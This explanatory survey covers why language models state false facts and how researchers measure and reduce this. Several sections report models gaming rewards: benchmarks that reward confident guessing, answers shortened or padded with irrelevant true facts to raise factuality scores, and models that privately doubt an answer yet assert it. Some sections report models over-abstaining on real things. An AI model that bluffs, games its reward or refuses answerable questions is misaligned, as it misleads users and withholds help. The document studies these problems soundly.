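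They therefore compared the right start of an answer, such as "L" for London, with a wrong start for the same kind of answer, choosing starts that the model had rated about equally likely. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These figures would result if a model recognised the right start in about a fifth to a third of cases and favoured either start equally often in the rest. So hints reveal stored knowledge, but on the hardest questions, much of their benefit may come from making the answer easier to guess.

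This weakens the 95% to 98% figures more than it weakens the case for recall failures. In most cases where GPT-5 encodes a fact but doesn't know it without thinking, it can answer in one direction without a passage, so the evidence that it stores those facts doesn't depend on the encoding tasks.

### Remedies in prompting and training

The simplest remedy for a user is to switch thinking on. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that even models trained to reason recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, although the instruction does not improve their mathematics. To recall Australia's capital, for instance, a model might first go through the major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. Asking the model to list related facts before it answers relies on the same effect. Thinking takes longer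 and costs more, though, and it was needed for only 10% to 20% of the facts in WikiProfile. It can also change how often a model declines to answer.

Choosing among several attempts has limited benefit. In *Thinking to Recall*, keeping only attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers checked those facts with a web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 possible characters and pick the most convincing continuation. For two thirds of the questions, at least one candidate was correct, but the model usually chose its own wrong answer instead.

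Training can make stored facts easier to reach. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model samples several answers to a question and training makes the correct ones more likely. The models answered without thinking, and the researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training set. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
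|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Most of the newly correct answers were probably already in the weights. On Natural Questions, the trained models found as many right answers in one or two samples as the original models had in 16 or 32, but with 256 samples the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. The most useful training questions were those that the model had answered wrongly in all 128 earlier samples. It occasionally got one right during training, and the reward made that answer more likely. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the same gain, so there the model may mainly have learned what kind of answer the test requires.

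Developers can reduce the reversal curse by changing the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" would become "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington", so the model also learns to predict the name from the film. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

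None of this helps much when the model holds few of the relevant facts. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to train a model's thinking, which raised its TriviaQA score by 9.9 points but its SimpleQA score by only 0.6. Yang and colleagues saw no meaningful gain on SimpleQA in any of their three small models, which rarely produced a correct answer that training could reward.

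## When a model should say it does not know

A model that lacks a fact, or fails to recall it, makes a false statement only if it answers anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Replying "I don't know" would have avoided the errors but left the question unanswered. Whether a model should answer when unsure depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

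### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention earns 0. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - \lambda(1-p)$. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The last column of the table gives the expected score of a model that is 60% sure and answers.

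| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a random guess at a birthday is worth making. AA-Omniscience's index corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = 1$. No single penalty suits every use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating the capacity of a lift.

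### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two steps. They first show that a base model, which has only been pretrained, will make errors even if its training text contains none.

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The researchers imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half training text and half random falsehoods. If it is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"), the model's own output contains errors at a rate of at least

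$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up only half of the test. A falsehood that the classifier accepts has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. For birthdays the second term is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold and how often the training text does. It should be small after pretraining, since otherwise the model could fit its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

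Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the classifier rarely makes mistakes there. Birthdays follow none. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

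where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples about birthdays, the second and third terms each take off about half a percentage point, so the error rate is at least 18.9% minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound tells us nothing.

The theorem relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once estimates how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the data never gave. A base model imitates text in which people state birthdays, so it states one for these people too. The theorem does not mean that the model forgets the birthdays it read once.

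The assumptions are unrealistic, but most of them favour the model. Under them, the training text has no errors, each fact has one wording, and the questions people ask resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail.

*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of this framework, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth because it counts as a fact whatever the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it says something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem by separating valid from false statements at the start.

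A more serious limitation is that the singleton rate explains only some errors. Publications usually appear in several places, such as home pages and reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The theorem allows for these errors because it sets only a minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly. The theorem also doesn't cover the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, because those facts were in the weights.

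### Why guessing survives later training

The second step concerns post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers could teach the model to abstain during these stages, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because a score that counts only right answers sets $\lambda$ to 0. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still rate such a reply below a helpful one with factual errors.

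A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction that rewards only right answers, so the model should always guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
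| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate on the plain questions, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The last row also shows that GPT-5-mini lost little by abstaining. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only six of them right.

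Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess in an exam and be cautious elsewhere, and the same model could do well at every penalty. They want established benchmarks to adopt such rubrics, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

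They illustrated the incentive with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. These are the results on plain SimpleQA questions, with the error rates calculated from the published scores at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
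| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. But a penalty for wrong answers slightly above 0.5 would make it worthwhile for every model. When the prompt stated the penalty, the method improved the scores at every penalty tested. At zero penalty the models could not abstain, so they chose the better of their two answers.

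However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes two other studies in which models responded weakly to the penalty. In RiskEval, the abstention rate barely changed as the stated penalty rose, and in the other study, an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. An open rubric can measure this fault, but models will probably need training to follow it.

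The argument about incentives also leaves open how much guessing the tests cause. It shows which behaviour they favour, but nobody in this work trained comparable models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a cautious model while the usual tests remain in place. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question.

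### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers have concluded from results like these that language models will always hallucinate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, list several proofs used to support this conclusion. Some show that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every claim. Another shows that a model can reduce invalid output below a certain level only by losing much of the variety of its output.

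A model can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their theorem applies only to base models with a small $\delta$. A model that abstains where the training text would have given an answer has a large $\delta$, so the theorem no longer implies that it must make errors.

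Some researchers call a model poorly calibrated when its output does not match its training text. This is confusing, because such a model can still be calibrated in the usual sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable. The practical difficulty is getting a model to abstain on the right questions.

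### Signals of uncertainty

The most direct signal that a model knows an answer is the probability of the answer's tokens. This signal works best when the possible answers are fixed. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched it less closely afterwards. In free text, a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) found in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* that the token probabilities of Pythia-12B, an older model with public training data, were almost the same whether or not that data contained the answer.

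A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. In mid-2025, most models on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, had calibration errors above 70%. Even a low calibration error would not be enough because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

Semantic entropy deals with the problem of wording. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are:

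$$H = -\sum_{k} P(C_k)\log_2 P(C_k),$$

where $P(C_k)$ is the share of samples in group $C_k$. The table shows three invented sets of ten samples.

| Question | Ten samples | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" 5, "It is Paris" 3, "The capital is Paris" 2 | 1.49 bits | 0 bits |
| A little-known person's birthday | 7 March 4, 15 June 3, 1 January 2, 9 May 1 | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits |
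| Capital of Australia | "Sydney" 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Without grouping, the answers about Paris look almost as uncertain as the invented birthdays. The third row shows the method's weakness, which is that resampling cannot reveal a mistake the model always repeats. The capital is Canberra, but the model consistently gives a wrong answer.

Other signals come from inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises a name. By changing these patterns, they could make the model refuse questions about names it knew or invent details about names it did not. However, a model that recognises a name may still lack a particular fact. It may know a good deal about Adam Kalai's research, for example, but not his birthday.

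AUROC is a common measure of how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues report that values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, with semantic entropy averaging 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

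They distinguish this ability, called discrimination, from calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are no use for choosing which answers to withhold. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model gives 75 right and 25 wrong answers to 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting its error rate to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers, or 39 of the 75. It would still withhold about 28% of them at an AUROC of 0.85, and the share would fall below 5% only from about 0.95.

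Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. Others expect better probes to find knowledge that does not appear in a model's output, as the *Inside-Out* experiments did for four kinds of fact. Yona and colleagues reply that such probes would have to work across the whole range of rare facts, and truthfulness probes have so far generalised poorly. The simulation shows what is lost at a given AUROC, but it does not show how high AUROC could go.

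### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the answering rule into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule at $\lambda = 1$. The model samples several replies to each question, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model produces two wrong answers and two abstentions. If only right answers earned points, all four replies would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. In a group of two right answers and two abstentions, training makes abstention less likely.

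This method can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) points out that in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score higher however small the penalty. The algorithm also divides scores by their spread within the group, so a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect in such a group as a penalty of 10. The model can end up abstaining on nearly everything, at which point all its replies score the same and learning stops.

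*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model full credit both for right answers and for admitting uncertainty. By that score alone, the safest choice is never to answer. The paper argues that the model still answers when confident because doing so changes its behaviour least. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, which are often about obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. These rates don't show how many right answers it withheld, so readers also need its accuracy when it must answer.

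Training one model to adapt to different penalties is harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that, in one experiment, the threshold stated in the prompt did not affect a model's decisions even after reinforcement learning with it there. In another, a single model responded only weakly to the penalty. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a fixed confidence cut-off applied from outside.

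### Thinking and unanswerable questions

Thinking helps models recall facts, but it may also make them less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have a false premise or no known answer. Others leave out essential information. One, for example, asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers also made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

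One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of training models to reason. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and did worse even in mathematics and science. They often made up information that was missing from the question.

Giving the reasoning model s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 512 made its answers more accurate. With the larger limit, it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

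The models often expressed doubt in their thinking and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. A likely cause is training that rewards only correct answers. In one open series of models, abstention fell after a stage of such training. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models and did not add many unnecessary refusals.

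All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure does not describe current ones such as Gemini 4, which can have very low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking about invented things is a simple way to test whether a model guesses, because no correct description exists. Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, or asked about it as if it did. The figures below are the shares of replies about invented terms in which the model did not abstain.

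| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where …?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium thinking | 2.4% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 27.1% |

Most of these models could usually tell that a term was invented when asked directly, but they were much more likely to explain it when the question assumed it existed. Users who are unsure whether something is real are therefore better off asking that first. Larger models were not always more cautious. Within the Qwen 3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model made up answers more often than the 14-billion one in every category. Specialised training did not reliably help either. It roughly halved the rate of made-up answers for a medical version of Gemma but raised it from 64% to 90% for a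 legal version of Mistral.

The effect of thinking is less clear here than in AbstentionBench. The reasoning models generally invented more than the ordinary ones, except when asked whether something existed. But the models came from different families, so other differences may explain the gap. GPT-OSS invented less at the medium thinking level than at the low one, although these figures leave out replies it never finished.

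Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented concept as a hallucination. This rule is fair for a train crash that never happened, but less fair for "levamisole dermatitis", which a reader could reasonably take to mean a skin reaction to the drug levamisole. In a sample of 64 replies that abstained, 17% still included a false claim about something related.

Llama 3.1 8B did well overall, but it also declined comparatively many questions about things that exist, so a low rate is not always a sign of good judgement. Across models and question types, abstention on invented things correlated strongly with abstention on rare real things (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). The benchmark is therefore a reasonable stand-in for questions about rare things, whose answers are hard to check.

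### Checking the training data

Kusuma and colleagues' system, RETAIN, uses Pythia's training data to determine whether the model should answer a question, rather than relying on the model's own estimate of what it knows. It searches the data for the ten passages closest to the question, and a classifier predicts which of them, if any, contain the answer. If it finds none, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, the system adds the first suitable passage to the prompt and the model answers.

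RETAIN was tested on trivia questions sorted by whether Pythia's training data contained the answer. It reached an F-score of 58.6, compared with 40.1 for the best method that trained the model to judge its own knowledge. It also refused to answer 87.6% of a separate set of questions that even people cannot answer.

Much of the improvement came from better answers rather than better abstention. About 95% of the test questions were answerable, and giving the model retrieved passages raised its score from 30.8 to 40.0 without any extra training. RETAIN is a document retrieval system that searches the model's training data. Finding a fact there shows that the model was trained on it, but not that the model stored it. Outsiders cannot apply the method to most commercial models because their training data are private.

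The study shows that wrong answers are misleading evidence of a knowledge gap. An earlier method treated a question as unanswerable if the model failed to answer it correctly every time. For 94.7% of those questions, the training data contained the answer. Training a model to say "I don't know" to all of them could teach it to withhold facts that it stores but does not always recall.

### Expressing uncertainty instead of refusing

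Yona and colleagues argue that a model can give its best answer and indicate how confident it is, rather than either answering confidently or refusing. They call this faithful uncertainty when the wording matches the model's internal confidence, measured by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it, would also help determine when a model with search tools should look something up.

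Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. At $\lambda = 3$ it should withhold them all, including about 60 right ones. If it instead gives them with a suitable warning, readers can apply their own thresholds. Someone doing a pub quiz might accept a 60% answer, while a nurse checking a dose would look up the dose.

This goal is easier to reach than perfect factuality because the model only has to report its own state accurately, whether or not that state matches the world. For the same reason, reaching it does not correct consistent mistakes. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital would be faithful if it said so with confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. They also redefine hallucination as a confident error, which excludes hedged falsehoods. Hallucinations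 by that definition could therefore fall while the number of false statements stayed the same.

Training a model to express its uncertainty faithfully is difficult. A fixed set of examples with the answer "I don't know" will be wrong for any fact the model does know, and further training changes what it knows. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears, regardless of its confidence.

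Users may prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues respond that a model can mark only the doubtful part, such as a date or a line of code. Kalai and colleagues raise the concern that some people ignore low-confidence warnings. For those users, withholding a doubtful answer may still be safer.

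## Errors that build up in long answers

Because a model predicts each token partly from what it has already written, an early false claim can lead to others. In Wang and colleagues' example of this snowballing, GPT-4 wrongly said that John P. Hale, a New Hampshire senator, had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately about Hale's university, it correctly answered Bowdoin, so it had the fact that contradicted its claim.

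### The original experiment and later models

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, senators' universities and flight connections. Such questions are too hard to settle in one pass through a model's layers, yet both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. When that first word was wrong, they went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

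The researchers then gave each model its own false justifications in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Every claim in this test was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. The figures don't show how often the models would have rejected true claims.

Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But in about 95% of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Models that think before answering don't commit to "yes" or "no" at the start, so the original error rates are out of date. A false step in their thinking can still cause errors in later steps.

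Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether three later open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, would take back their own wrong answers. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model might name Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers then let the model continue its answer. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of these answers on one set of questions and 15% on another. The other two models took back between 1.5% and 13%.

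*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) likewise reports that models miss errors in their own output that they catch elsewhere. It also found that adding the word "Wait" after a mistake led models to correct it more often. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they often write such words unprompted, so the low rates above do not apply to those models. Errors can also carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next, which HalluHard tests.

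### How errors add up

Even without snowballing, a small error rate per claim makes a long answer unlikely to be entirely right. If each of $n$ claims has a probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all claims right}) = (1-e)^n.$$

At 2% per claim, 50 claims are all right with a probability of $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$.

| Error per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
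|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

For a 90% chance that all 50 claims are right, the error rate would have to be about 0.2%.

Real errors are not independent, because a model is much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose it makes no mistakes on nine subjects out of ten and gets 20% of its claims wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 2%, but about 90% of its 50-claim answers are entirely right. A reader can't tell from the average alone whether errors are spread over all answers or concentrated in a few.

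The error rate also changes within an answer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the claims were right at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. They tested three explanations:

- **Errors spread.** They changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The sentences that followed were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. In ordinary biographies, the correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was only about 0.1, and it vanished at greater distances.
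- **Long text is harder to continue.** A section on the person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words on another topic or 450.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when the model wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the third explanation is the main one. Their first test is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. Giving Ford the wrong profession might have affected much more of the text.

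Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link between neighbouring errors in the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Some of this link may come from difficult passages, where several claims are wrong for the same reason.

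In Chakrabarti's results for one set of long answers, the 32-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate grew faster relative to its starting level, but the model was far more accurate throughout. These results therefore don't support Chakrabarti's broader conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

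### Changing how the next word is chosen

Factual decoding methods leave the weights alone and change the rule for picking tokens. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", compares the prediction at the model's last layer with one read from an earlier layer. Among tokens that the last layer considers reasonably likely, it favours those whose probability has grown most:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{last}}(x) - \log p_{\text{early}}(x).$$

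Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. An early layer gives Sydney a probability of 50% and Canberra 5%, while the last layer gives them 45% and 35%. Ordinary decoding would most likely produce Sydney. DoLa would choose Canberra because its probability grew sevenfold between the two layers, while Sydney's fell.

DoLa assumes that later layers add factual knowledge to the common word patterns found in earlier ones. This is at best a rough approximation, given the evidence that models recall facts through varying sets of layers. In results collected by Wang and colleagues, DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's score from 58.6% to 62.2% on a test of choosing true continuations of Wikipedia passages, but raised LLaMA 65B's only from 72.2% to 72.4%. Both models date from 2023, and the test did not involve writing long answers.

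Chakrabarti tried a different kind of decoding, in which a second, usually stronger model also scores the possible next tokens. Where the two models' predictions diverge sharply, the method lowers the probability of tokens on which the difference is unusual. The method cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. Some of the gain may come from the second model's knowledge, and anyone able to run a stronger model could instead ask it the question directly.

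### Checking a draft

Chain-of-Verification has the model check its own work in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York City that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft. Here the answer should be Chicago.
4. It revises the draft and removes Clinton.

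The third step matters most, because a model that can see its draft tends to repeat the mistake. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the method raised LLaMA 65B's FActScore on biographies from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Each biography therefore had roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, so most of the lost facts were unsupported. Like resampling, the method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

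Another way to check a claim without search is to read the model's internal vectors. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three models. Methods that read internal vectors generally did better than those based on output probabilities. The paper's new method, INTRA, had the best average performance.

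INTRA feeds a single claim $y$ to the model, without the question or the surrounding answer. At each layer $l$, it combines the vectors of the claim's tokens into one, and a simple classifier turns this into a probability $p_l$ that the claim is true. The final score is a weighted sum over the middle third of the layers,

$$\text{INTRA}(y) = \sum_{l} \beta_l\, q(p_l) + b,$$

where $q$ puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and training sets the weights $\beta_l$ and the constant $b$.

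Presenting the claim alone may be important to the design. Yang and Jia trained similar classifiers on true and false answers, then applied them to a model partway through its own answer. The classifiers were better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer than whether the answer was correct. A model's internal signals can evidently be biased towards an answer it has just given, even when that answer is wrong, and presenting the claim alone avoids this bias.

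Checking claims without search saves up to several seconds per claim, which makes it attractive for training, where a system has to check huge numbers of them. It cannot verify events after the training cutoff, and it inherits any false information stored in the model's weights.

### Reasoning models that hallucinate more

Developers can also train a model to make fewer false claims. Ordinary reasoning training, which mostly rewards correct final answers in mathematics and coding, may increase them. Li and Ng (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They define the hallucination rate as the share of untruthful answers or wrong judgements. The table instead shows the share of truthful or correct answers, so higher figures are better.

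| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

OpenAI's o1 improved on all three tests, so the effect does not occur in every model. The HaluEval figures also need caution, because models choose which of two answers is correct and guessing would score about 50%. A score of 14.6% suggests that something besides missing knowledge went wrong, perhaps replies that the grader couldn't use.

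*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributes the difference to how the models were trained. Fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination. Reinforcement learning without that first stage increased it, as did distillation alone, which trains a model on another model's output. The result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model, fits this account, but DeepSeek-R1 went through a fuller training process and still did worse than V3.

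Li and Ng argue that rewarding only the final answer gives a model no incentive to keep its intermediate steps true. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also never receives a reward to learn from. Their method therefore checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against supplied evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. With this training, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval.

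### Rewarding verified claims

Li and Ng tested short answers, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in long ones. Across six test sets, web searches supported an average of 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims but only 44.7% of R1's. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so current models may not have this gap.

A long answer has no single correct version to reward, so Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to extract and check its claims during training. They cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, the reward is

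$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}].$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third gives a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Each term in the reward blocks a shortcut to a high score. If the reward were $F/T$, one safe fact would score as well as 50 correct ones. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a model trained only on whether its sentences were supported soon began writing much shorter answers. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for very short answers and rubrics that reward covering what the prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues' $T+1$ also discourages short answers, because an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 50 scores 0.98.

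A model rewarded for detail can also raise its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. The table shows how the terms affected Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
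|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
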